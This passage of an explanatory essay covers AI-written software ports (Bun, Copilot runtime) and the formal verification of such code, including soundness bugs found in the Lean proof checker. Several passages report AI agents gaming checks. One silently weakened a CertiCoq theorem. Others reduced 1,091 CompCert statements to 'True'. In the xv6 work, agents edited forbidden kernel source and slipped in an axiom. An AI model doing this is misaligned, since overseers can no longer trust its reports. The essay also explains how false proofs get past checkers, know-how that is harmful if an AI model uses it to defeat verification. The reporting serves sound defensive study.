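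Reaching that limit triggered an older mistake. The original Zig code made another list one position too short, so the program could try to write just past its end. Projects hardly ever reached the old limit of 8.4 million names, but they did reach the lower one, and Bun crashed. The crash was the better outcome, because Rust checks for such writes and stops the program. The Zig builds for Linux and macOS left out those checks to save time, so they would have overwritten whatever came next in memory.

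A person who read this file would probably have noticed the stand-in, because the comment beside it made clear that the work was unfinished. Reading more of the code would therefore have prevented some regressions, but perhaps not the one with the assertion.

### A list of 13,000 places to look

Rust lets programmers mark code as an unsafe block, where the compiler does not enforce all its memory-safety rules. Bun needs many of these blocks, partly because it depends on large C and C++ libraries that Rust can't check. In July, Sumner counted about 13,000 uses of the word "unsafe", covering about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust. More than three quarters of the blocks were a single line, such as a call to a C library.

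The number of `unsafe` blocks is less alarming than it sounds for a port meant to improve memory safety, because the Zig version had the same dangers with nothing to mark them. In Rust, a reviewer looking for memory faults can list every `unsafe` block with one search. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI generated a week after the merge, found 13,365 blocks this way and sorted them by what it would take to remove each one. Performance, habits carried over from Zig and calls to other languages accounted for two thirds of them. According to the audit, most of the blocks could be removed.

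At 360 lines an hour, a person could read 27,000 lines in 75 hours, but that estimate is too low because a reviewer judging whether a one-line call to a C library is safe must also read the surrounding code and check the library's requirements. At five minutes a block, reviewing 13,365 blocks would take more than 1,100 hours, which is still about half the time needed to read all the Rust. Reviewers could begin with the blocks that handle data from untrusted sources.

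The list covers only memory faults, and neither the lost file nor the number 64 involved an unsafe block. Even for memory faults, it is only a starting point, because an unsafe block may rely on a value that safe code elsewhere calculated wrongly. The list also leaves out Bun's C and C++ code.

### Whether anyone has to read it all

Critics of the port doubt that anyone has read and understood the million lines, and by Sumner's own account no one has. Many people who depend on that code may never have heard of Bun, because they only install software that runs on it.

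Sumner answers that anyone who understood the Zig code will understand the Rust, since the Rust is a translation of it. That familiarity helps with maintenance, because when something breaks, the team knows where to look and how that part is supposed to work. It helps less with finding faults, because a reader who recognizes a line is likely to assume that it still does what it used to do, and most of the regressions were in lines like that.

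Others answer that how the project validates the code matters more than who has read it. Since the merge, the team has run 11 rounds of AI security review and dealt with the findings. It also fuzzes all of Bun's parsers around the clock. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 fixes. Agents wrote these small changes and people reviewed them, although nobody read the whole port.

The port also fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the last Zig release. In one of his tests, a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times ended up using 609 MB of memory, down from 6,745 MB. If those counts are fair, users are probably better off with code that nobody has read in full than with the old code, which people had written and reviewed in the usual way. But the 128 and the 19 are not directly comparable, because the team had years of reports about the old version and, when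 Sumner wrote, eight weeks of experience with the new one.

### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub's Copilot runtime manages an AI agent's sessions, tools and calls to models, and programs such as VS Code depend on it. Toub (2026) reports in GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, that the migration produced 800,000 lines of production Rust. Toub estimates, in a passage quoted by Downie (2026) in *Making the migration affordable*, that the work would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

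Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, adds that agents wrote most of the code in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000. GitHub promoted the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub drove the port but teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. Jovanović also notes that no human read all 800,000 lines.

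According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), GitHub replaced the Copilot runtime's TypeScript code piece by piece, in 128 proposed changes, and kept releasing new versions throughout. If something broke after a change, the cause was probably in the piece just replaced. Sumner had rejected this approach for Bun because it requires temporary code to connect old parts to new ones.

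Smaller pieces are easier to review, but these still averaged more than 6,000 lines, and about nine arrived each week. At 360 lines an hour, reading them all would have taken about 150 hours a week, which is full-time work for four people.

### What the authors chose to measure

All three projects spent less on writing each line than it would cost to have someone read it:

| Project | Machine-written lines | Cost of model use | Cost per line |
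|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 100,000 | $20,000 | 20 cents |
| Bun | 1,009,272 | $165,000 | 16 cents |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 | $120,000 | 15 cents |

A reviewer who costs $100 an hour and reads 360 lines in that time costs about 28 cents a line. The projects' cost figures leave out the engineers' time, but they help explain why none of these projects had people read all the code. The companies reported these figures themselves, along with the times, the test results and most of the benchmarks.

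Such a project looks best on those measures. The estimates of how long people would have needed (a year for three engineers, or a year or two for a team) are guesses about work that nobody did. Neither Carlini nor Sumner reports how many faults an independent expert finds in a random sample of the code, which would be the most useful figure here. Reading 5,000 lines of Bun at 360 lines an hour would take only about 14 hours, though a sample that small could miss rare faults.

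Companies also have little reason to write about projects that fail. Carlini is a partial exception. He reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler and that the one Opus 4.5 produced could not compile any large real project. For ports like Bun's, nobody outside the companies knows how many others have tried and given up. The three successes show that agents can do such work, and the accounts of what went wrong are useful to anyone attempting it, but we can't estimate from them how often such attempts succeed.

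Outsiders can check some of the claims. Sumner wrote that Claude Code had been running on the Rust version since June and that "barely anyone noticed". The developer Simon Willison searched his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the new runtime was in use, but doesn't show whether it caused problems.

Regehr's test of the C compiler is better evidence than any of the companies' figures, because he chose the measure and Anthropic had no say in the result. Bun should be even easier to test this way, because a port only has to match the program it replaces, while a new compiler has to follow the C standard, which is long and sometimes ambiguous. Anyone can give the last Zig version and the Rust version the same input and look for differences. This would have immediately exposed one of the 19 regressions,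 in which the Rust version crashed on a certain kind of text file with an odd number of bytes, where the Zig version had ignored the last byte and returned the text.

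## Proving machine-written code correct

Running two versions of Bun side by side can reveal a difference only on inputs that somebody tries, while a proof can cover every input. Once a proof checker has accepted a proof that a program meets its specification, reviewers can concentrate on reading the specification.

The specification for a function that sorts a list might require the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The code might be 300 lines of tricks for a particular processor. A reviewer who agrees with the specification doesn't need to follow the tricks or the proof. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) points out that once the statement is right, only the existence of its proof matters, at least until somebody changes the code and has to repair the proof.

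The survey *QED at Large* (2020) summarizes Pollack's argument that no proof checker can answer the informal question of whether the statement means what people intended.

### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel. In 2009 it became the first general-purpose kernel with a formal proof, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and coding, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. The kernel must therefore have had fewer than 10,000 lines of C. At that rate, a proof of all of Linux would take more than 80,000 person-years.

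The proof shows that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows. Later work extended the proof to the binary, so users don't have to trust the C compiler. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the proof's limits. The verified kernel runs on one processor core and mostly deals with interrupts by checking for them at a few chosen points. The proof assumes that the hardware translates memory addresses correctly if the kernel follows certain rules. It also excludes devices that write to memory directly, so a disk controller that wrote to the wrong address could overwrite the kernel's data without contradicting the proof.

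CompCert is the best-known compiler with a proof. Its first verified version had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) and took three person-years, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompCert4Lean*, report. The main theorem concerns a C program p that CompCert successfully compiles into an assembly program a:

`compile(p) = OK(a) ⟹ every behavior of a is a behavior that C allows for p`

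The guarantee holds if p never does anything that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The proof begins after CompCert has parsed the source and worked out its types. It ends before CompCert prints the assembly code for other tools to assemble and link.

In 2011 Regehr's group tested CompCert with Csmith and found bugs in the unproved front end but none in the proved optimization passes, as Kiran Gopinathan recalls in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). In GCC and LLVM, by contrast, random testing finds most bugs in the optimizers.

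Later experience was similar. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reports two bugs in the front end's rules for interpreting source code and a few subtle ones in the back ends, all in specifications or unproved code. Most were in the final step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. According to the paper, CompCert releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. This comparison probably overstates CompCert's advantage, since GCC is much larger and has far more users to report bugs, but the absence of bugs in the proved parts is hard to explain except by the proof.

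### Converting zlib to Lean

Both of those proofs took years of expert work. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean with little guidance. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean program for the zlib format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core.
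2. The Lean program passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude proved key properties of the program as theorems.
4. Claude began writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote the essay.

In the fourth step, the readable program is the specification for the fast one. This is a good approach whenever a simple, slow program exists, because people can read the slow program and leave the fast one to the proof checker.

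The converted library, lean-zip, has a round-trip theorem. In plain words, compressing any data and then decompressing the result gives back the original data, at every compression level. If d is the data and ℓ is the level, the first version of the theorem was:

`size(d) < 2^30 ⟹ decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok(d)`

Here "ok" means that decompression finished without an error. The limit of 2^30 bytes, about a gigabyte, has nothing to do with the zlib format. Claude chose it because its method of proof needed a bound on the number of steps. In a later version, shown in slides from Lean, the caller sets a maximum output size m instead:

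`size(d) ≤ m ⟹ decompress(compress(d, ℓ), m) = ok(d)`

This may sound like a complete description of a compression library, but a program that compresses nothing also satisfies it:

`compress(d, ℓ) = d`

`decompress(d, m) = ok(d)`

Decompressing the output always returns d, and Lean would accept a very short proof of that. This program would fail zlib's test suite because it couldn't read existing zlib files. A further theorem could require the output to be in DEFLATE format, but the program still wouldn't have to make anything smaller, because DEFLATE allows a compressor to store data unchanged.

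The round-trip theorem also doesn't cover speed or memory use, and it applies only to data that lean-zip compressed. A server also has to decompress files from strangers, some of which are damaged or malicious.

### What fuzzing found in lean-zip

Gopinathan gave a Claude agent a copy of lean-zip and asked it to look for bugs. He first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might give up early if it knew the code had been proved correct. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs. It found no memory faults in the proved code and two faults elsewhere.

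The first was in the parser for ZIP archives, which had no proofs. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop, so an attacker could use such a file to shut down a service. Like Heartbleed, the fault came from using a length supplied by the sender without checking it.

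The second fault was in the Lean runtime function that reserves memory for arrays. To store n bytes, it reserved n + 24, and the sum had to fit in 64 bits. If n was 2^64 − 1, the sum was 2^64 + 23, which wrapped around to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and let the program read far more than that into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault, so it could affect other Lean programs, even those carefully proved correct. A fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

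The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but the theorems probably don't explain all of it. Lean manages memory automatically and guards against reading outside an array, so unproved Lean code would also have had few memory faults. The fuzzers could also have missed wrong output, though the round-trip theorem rules out one important kind by guaranteeing that the original data is recovered.

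Anyone who relies on lean-zip still has to audit several things, or trust somebody else to:

| What to audit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Specification | A useless program satisfies the theorem |
| Unproved code at the edges | A parser accepts a false length |
| Runtime | The memory manager reserves too little space |
| Compilers | Lean's compiler, or the C compiler that processes its output, mistranslates the proved code |
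| Hardware assumptions | The processor behaves differently from its description |

The proof checker belongs on the list too, since it can have bugs of its own.

### Mistakes in specifications

The specification takes the most judgement to audit, and it can be long. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* (2025), a verification engineer had Claude formalize a research paper in Lean, and definitions made up more than 60% of the resulting code. Lean checked the theorems, but a person would have had to audit the definitions to know what the theorems meant.

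People write faulty specifications too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found bugs in the specifications of code that engineers had already verified, some of them several years old. In some cases the verifier could never reach the point where it should have checked a property, so the check passed without testing anything.

A theorem can also be true simply because of how its terms are defined. In a forum discussion of *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, one programmer described AI-written specifications that define "valid" as "P or Q" and then include a proof that nothing is valid if both P and Q are false, which would be true of any program. In this programmer's experience, the only people who avoided this mistake already knew how to write specifications.

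One project, OSS-Verify, tries to avoid writing a specification. It takes the small programs already written to fuzz a library and proves that they never crash, break memory safety or fail an assertion, for any input smaller than 64 MB. According to *Pre-QED* (2026), the proof covers only the calls those programs make, not other uses of the library. It also can't show that an answer is right unless somebody wrote an assertion about it. Still, it covers every input up to the size limit, while fuzzing tests millions of random ones, and nobody has to learn a specification language.

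### AI-written proofs about compilers

Proofs about systems code were difficult for AI until recently. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) shows language models failing to prove one of seL4's own theorems, even after several rounds of feedback from the proof assistant. But in February, a coding agent had written a long proof about a compiler, with a similar human proof to follow.

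Paraskevopoulou used Claude Opus 4.6 to prove the correctness of one pass of CertiCoq, a compiler for Rocq's own language (*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, 2026). The pass names every intermediate result, so that f(g(x)) becomes "let y = g(x), then f(y)". Experts had spent several months proving a related pass. Claude used their proof as a template and wrote about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours, while Paraskevopoulou gave advice in ordinary language.

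Claude couldn't prove that a source program which runs forever still runs forever after compilation. It removed a condition from the theorem and proved the weaker version without reporting the difficulty. Rocq accepted the proof because it was a valid proof of the new statement. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when the top-level theorem needed the missing condition.

Wang and colleagues had the same problem on a larger scale when they used agents to convert CompCert's verified core from Rocq to Lean. The conversion took about six weeks under one expert and turned about 149,000 lines of code into about 392,000. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. The code compiled, but an audit by other agents found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which is trivial to prove. If the work had continued from there,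 the project could have ended with a large set of accepted proofs that established nothing about the compiler.

The agents repaired the statements over 11 broad rounds of review before attempting most of the proofs. From then on, the workflow prevented an agent from changing a statement just because it was hard to prove. In one later case, agents constructed a counterexample to a translated theorem about floating-point numbers. The translation had dropped two of the theorem's assumptions, which the agents restored.

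The auditors could compare each statement with the Rocq original. Most projects lack this advantage, because a new program has no original. Even for CompCert, nobody has formally proved that the two versions are equivalent, but Wang and colleagues compiled more than 18,000 test programs with both and got identical intermediate code at every stage they compared.

After finishing the port, they gave an agent 24 hours to make the Lean version of the compiler produce faster programs. Running time on 29 test programs fell by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, while the same agent achieved a 2.3% reduction working in Rocq. One attempt in each language is too little to show that Lean caused the difference. The more important result for reviewers is that the correctness theorem and its assumptions stayed the same, so anyone who trusted the theorem could accept a new optimization without working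 out why it was safe.

The same idea could help with Rust's unsafe blocks, which are common in Bun. A team at Google is developing a tool that lets programmers write the conditions for an unsafe operation as Lean specifications beside the code. According to Lean's slides, an AI agent has already used the tool to write unsafe Rust and prove the code sound.

### A kernel proved in 102 days

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who work at MIT, used Claude Code to prove its kernel correct in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, and the proof development has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000. Unlike seL4's proof, this one covers several processor cores, interrupts at any moment, devices that write directly to memory, and power failures.

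The proof is about the compiled binary, so it would catch a compiler mistake. For example, xv6 divides certain numbers by 360. GCC replaces the division with a shift, which divides by 8, and a multiplication by a large constant, which has the same effect as dividing by 45 when there is no remainder. Someone reading the C code wouldn't see this step, but the proof covers it.

The main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted errors. A computer that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so the two researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program obtaining another's secret data, which is a large omission for a kernel.

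The work uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel, including some that could crash it, and one was in a program that runs on it. Another was in the official model of the RISC-V processor, which the proof uses as its description of the hardware. The last was in the tool that translates this model into Lean.

Agents tried to get around one of the kernel bugs while trying to prove correct the function that allocates records for new files. The original claim was unprovable because a related function had a bug. In one attempt, an agent changed the kernel's source to make the proof work. In another, an agent added an axiom, a statement that Rocq accepts without proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich caught the first change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom that the main theorem depends on.

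No such report could show that an assumption was badly chosen. For a time, the crash-recovery theorem assumed that the computer always started with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it didn't cover recovery. An agent had recorded this in the project's notes, which eventually grew to 165,505 lines, but neither researcher had read that far. They found out when they asked an agent whether all the work was finished.

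To understand what the console theorem means, a reviewer has to read 4,627 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. That is far less than 1.6 million lines, but more than the kernel itself. The reduction should be greater for larger programs, because many projects can share the same processor model and a program's specification can grow more slowly than its code.

Proofs also need updating when the code changes. Any change to xv6 moves instructions around in the binary and breaks many of the proofs. Agents repaired them after 26 updates, usually in about 35 minutes, although one repair took more than 12 hours because the kernel's behavior had also changed. Nobody has tried this on anything near the size of Linux, which also changes far more often.

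### Asking for proofs to find bugs

Trying to prove something can expose a bug even if nobody finishes the proof. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared ordinary AI reviews with requests that involved formal proofs. One test used a flawed design in which the system could accept a transaction from someone who would be unable to pay its fee:

| Model | Ordinary review | With a formal proof |
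|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Missed the bug | Found it while attempting a proof |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed it and reported false bugs | Found it by reading a proof of an older design |
| GPT-5.4 | Found it | Not tried |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Found it | Not tried |

Claude Opus 4.8 did worse on a bug in the C++ code that had crashed a test machine. In repeated trials, it failed to find the bug when given only the code and the design document. When engineers added a formal specification and asked for a proof sketch, it wrote a wrong one. It found the bug only when they asked for a counterexample, a case where the code violates the specification.

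In that case, the specification helped more than the proof. Category Labs now writes the specification first, asks the model for counterexamples, fixes the design, and attempts a proof only when the model stops finding them. This order saves time because a model may spend days trying to prove something false. The company acknowledges that its sample is very small, and newer models may need less help. But the method takes little effort to try, and a maintainer can check a counterexample by running it.

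Category Labs had proved the design correct before it wrote the faulty C++ code, but that proof was about a model of the system, and the code differed from the model. A later proof connected the code to the model. The company thinks this later proof would have caught the bug if the engineers had done it earlier.

### Whether proved parts fit together

De Moura expects people to rebuild cryptography, storage, compilers and other basic software piece by piece, with a proof for each part. He argues that testing parts separately doesn't show that they work together, but that if each part is proved against a shared specification, "the composition is guaranteed correct by construction."

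Two parts can each meet their own specification and still break a property of the whole system. A commenter in the forum discussion objected that this is one of the most common ways for verified code to fail in practice, and pointed to examples collected by the researcher Pamela Zave. Another reader suggested that de Moura might mean a specification of the whole system that every part refers to. Such a specification would answer the objection, but somebody would have to write it and prove that the parts together satisfy it.

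xv6 provides a good example. Its kernel prints messages through a serial port, and so do ordinary programs. Each route checked that the port's buffer had room before adding a character, and the researchers had a valid proof for each. Suppose the buffer has one free space. Both routes check it, both find room, and both add a character, so the buffer overflows. Each proof had assumed sole control of the buffer, and the conflict appeared only when the researchers tried to combine the proofs into one theorem about the whole system.

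De Moura's claim therefore holds if someone also proves that the parts' assumptions are compatible. Verifying each library separately would not prove this. In xv6, the fix was to add a lock so that both routes take turns. The kernel's route had deliberately avoided locks so that students could still print error messages after their changes had frozen the rest of the system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich gave up that feature in the verified version, a choice that depended on the purpose they wanted the kernel to serve.

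## Searches for bugs in proof checkers

The proofs about xv6, CompCert and lean-zip all depend on a proof checker, and a soundness bug in the checker could make it accept a false proof. A checker's core is short enough for one expert to read in a few days, so proof checkers are a good test of whether careful auditing can make a trusted component safe. In 2026 several people used AI models to search proof checkers for bugs and found serious ones that experts had missed for years.

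The attackers usually tried to make a checker accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof and that implies every other statement.

### Stérin's search in March

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search for soundness bugs, with expert hints about where to look. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda (a Lean checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust), one in lean4lean (a Lean checker written in Lean), and none in Lean's official checker.

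Stérin cautioned that the hints for Rocq had been better, so the result doesn't show that Lean is safer. A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence by itself that a checker is free of bugs. If a checker has five bugs and the search has an independent 20% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

Lean's official checker did have bugs. *Test "nested-unused-param"* in Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, shows that version 4.28.0 accepts a false proof that people first learned about in July. New versions of Lean come out roughly monthly, and July's was 4.32, so the bug was very probably already there when Stérin searched.

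### The argument from independent checkers

De Moura argued the same month that no single checker has to be perfect, because a false proof would have to exploit the same bug in every independent checker at once. That seems unlikely if different people wrote the checkers in different languages.

The idea resembles N-version programming without the voting. A proof has to pass every checker, so one correct checker is enough to stop a false proof.

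Not every checker is independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean follows the official C++ code so closely that it probably has some of the same bugs. Checkers written by AI agents may also share bugs, since the repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that models can make the same mistakes.

### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating the following procedure on any positive whole number always leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to prove the conjecture for nearly a century.

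On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The official checker and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan, who had run the fuzzing experiment on lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The Lean developers posted a fix within an hour, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed the fix and suggested improvements. A corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

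Kumar had a commercial reason to publicize the bug. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he used it in the launch of his company, which relies on a rival checker called Candle that he helped to write. The bug is real regardless of his motive, since anyone could run the disproof through both checkers and see them accept it. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was a cheat.

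Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and that another could turn up tomorrow.

### The missing check

The bug was in how the official checker handles new data types. A programmer might define a person as a name plus a list of children, each of whom is also a person. The definition of "person" then refers to itself inside another type, the list. The checker makes a copy of the list type with "person" filled in, and checks the copy.

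Some container types also take an argument that their contents never use, such as a list with a label that none of its items mention. The label disappears from the special copy, and the checker examined only the copy. An attacker could therefore put a meaningless expression in the label, and later steps would treat it as valid. With the right expression, this was enough to prove False.

An ordinary Lean programmer could not have triggered the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that reads source code does check the label and rejects bad ones. Kumar's proof bypassed that check by using a metaprogram (code that runs while Lean processes a file) to send the definition directly to the official checker.

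Nanoda did examine the label, but it had a different bug. When an expression takes a field out of a record, it names the type of record that the field belongs to. Nanoda did not confirm that the name was right, so it could accept an expression like "the total on this invoice" for something that wasn't an invoice. Kumar's proof put just such an expression in the label:

| | Official checker | Week-old nanoda |
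|---|---|---|
| Examined the label | No | Yes |
| Could recognize this bad expression | Yes | No |
| Result | Accepted the proof | Accepted the proof |

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find both bugs.

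### Where the argument fails

De Moura was right that a false proof has to get past every checker, but it doesn't have to use the same bug each time. If W₁ is the set of false proofs that the first checker accepts and W₂ is the same set for the second, an attacker needs one proof in both:

`p ∈ W₁ ∩ W₂`

The proof p can be in W₁ because of one bug and in W₂ because of another, so it may be enough for each checker to have some bug, even if they share none.

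Not every pair of bugs will work, because both checkers must accept the whole file. If an attacker put two false proofs in one file, one for each checker, each checker would reject the proof meant for the other. The July bug was unusually easy to combine with others because the official checker ignored the label's contents, so an attacker could fill the label with any expression that the other checker wrongly accepted.

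### Checking a proof from a stranger

The Lean developers recommend different checks for different levels of risk. In everyday work, two blue check marks in the editor are enough to show that the official checker has accepted a proof. A user who trusts the author less can list the axioms the proof depends on or rerun the checker on the stored proof. For proofs that may be malicious, *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends a tool called comparator with external checkers turned on. The page classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, though most are probably honest attempts.

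Based on the instructions in Reservoir's *Comparator*, checking a proof takes five main steps:

1. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file, without needing to know the proof.
2. Comparator builds this file and the submitted proof in a sandbox, which limits what any code in them can do to the computer, and exports both as plain data.
3. It confirms that the submitted theorem, including every definition in its statement, matches the trusted one.
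4. It confirms that the proof uses only the axioms the user has allowed.
5. It runs the exported proof through the official checker, and through nanoda if the user has turned that on.

The third step would catch an agent that quietly weakened a theorem to make it easier to prove, as Claude did with the CertiCoq compiler. The export protects against metaprograms that tamper with the checker. On July 22, Lean's developers released a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a metaprogram could use the bug to get a proof of False accepted, but only if it ran in the same process as the official checker, where it already had cruder ways to cheat. Comparator users were safe because untrusted code never runs in the checker's process.

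Comparator did not protect users from Kumar's bug, because the bad definition was still present after the export. Nanoda might have protected them, but it is turned off in the sample settings, so anyone who copies those settings runs only one checker.

Comparator's instructions also state the benefit of a second checker more accurately than the Lean manual does. Under the instructions, users who turn nanoda on still have to assume that "The lean or the nanoda kernel are correct" ("kernel" here means the proof kernel). In July neither kernel was correct, so the guarantee didn't apply. The manual's assumption is that there is "no implementation bug affecting all of the used checkers simultaneously." Read literally, that assumption held in July, since no single bug affected both checkers, yet the false proof still passed.

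A person still has to judge what some proofs mean. Suppose a user asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, expecting "true" or "false". A solver could submit the hypothesis itself and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator would accept this, so its developers require another check for such questions, possibly by a person.

The sandbox also depends on the operating system. The recommended command works around a sandbox vulnerability that needed a fix in Linux 7.1. A checker with a few thousand lines of code can therefore depend on a kernel with tens of millions, at least when the proof comes from a stranger.

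### What a second checker would have caught

The July reports led to a much wider search for faults. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (August 2026) lists 12 changes to the official checker and related code. Five fixed soundness bugs, one fixed a possible soundness bug, and the rest mostly added precautions. Two of the five soundness bugs, including Kumar's, could affect comparator users who had nanoda turned off.

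In September the developers fixed three more ways to prove False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models and reported them. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that each requires a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly to people who check untrusted proofs.

One fault involved the checker's memory of earlier comparisons. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A as equal to C, even when a direct comparison of A and C would have failed, so its result could depend on which comparisons it had already made. A carefully built proof got different answers at two consecutive stages, which left the checker with two contradictory rules. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* shows that this fault was still in version 4.33.0, after the August repairs. After the developers described the problem publicly,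 an OpenAI agent used the description to produce two different exploits.

Another fault was in the safeguard against extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. If a program could extract a number from a proof, it might get 0 from one proof and 1 from another proof of the same statement, and 0 would have to equal 1. The checker forbids such extraction, but when it couldn't tell whether something was a statement, it assumed the thing wasn't one and skipped the safeguard.

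The third was in Lean's runtime, as was the array fault from the lean-zip experiment. The runtime keeps a 32-bit count of the references to each object and releases the object's memory when none remain. With at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow and wrap around, and the runtime would release memory that the checker was still using.

Together with the two from August's list, these make five faults in the official checker or its runtime that could affect someone checking an untrusted proof. An up-to-date nanoda would have caught the known exploits for four of them:

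| Fault in the official checker or its runtime | Month of fix | Does nanoda reject the known exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored unused arguments in nested types | July | Yes |
| Missed that some types might be statements | August | Yes |
| Let earlier comparisons change later answers | September | Yes |
| Allowed data to be extracted from some proofs | September | No |
| Released memory too early after a counter overflowed | September | Yes |

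In the fourth fault, Nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official checker. In his argument, de Moura had treated this case as the only danger. The Lean developers believe lean4lean does not have this bug, so as a third checker it would probably have rejected the proof, even though it isn't fully independent.

Four out of five is a large benefit, but nanoda would probably do less well against a skilled attacker, because most of these exploits targeted only the official checker. An attacker who also knew of a bug in nanoda could try to build a proof that used both, as Kumar did.

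### Why an old second checker is risky

The benefit of a second checker also depends on how quickly its users install fixes. Suppose attackers know of a usable bug in the official checker for 10 weeks of the year, and of one in nanoda for five. Someone who runs only the official checker is at risk for 10 weeks. If the timing of the bugs is unrelated, both checkers have a known bug at the same time for about one week a year on average (10 × 5 ÷ 52). Someone who runs both is at risk for less time than that, because attackers can't combine every pair of bugs.

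Suppose nanoda's five weeks come from five separate bugs, each fixed after a week, and a user installs each fix three weeks late. That user's copy has a known bug for 20 weeks, and the average overlap rises to nearly four weeks. Kumar's proof relied on a late update like this and worked on a version of nanoda that was only a week out of date. For this reason, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advises people who check potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

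The calculation assumes that people find bugs in the two checkers at unrelated times. If Breitner is right, a new model may instead expose bugs in both within days of each other. In the worst case, all five of nanoda's bad weeks would fall within the official checker's ten, and even a user who updated promptly would be exposed for five weeks.

The Lean developers now track new versions of nanoda daily. This way, users spend less time on a faulty version, but a malicious change slipped into nanoda would also reach them sooner. Changes to a second checker that updates automatically therefore need careful review.

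### The Lean Kernel Arena

Breitner had started organizing public tests before the July bug. He announced the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026 and used its discussion thread to help the first outsiders run it (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). One of them, James E. Hanson, noticed on the first day that nanoda wrongly accepted one kind of invalid theorem.

In late November, Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other. It tests whether each checker rejects 97 invalid proofs and accepts 150 valid ones. The tests also include 30 corner cases for which the organizers set no correct answer. The ranking puts checkers with the fewest wrong acceptances first, because accepting an invalid proof is worse than rejecting a valid one. Checkers can decline a test that uses features they don't support, and the Arena treats a crash or a timeout as declining.

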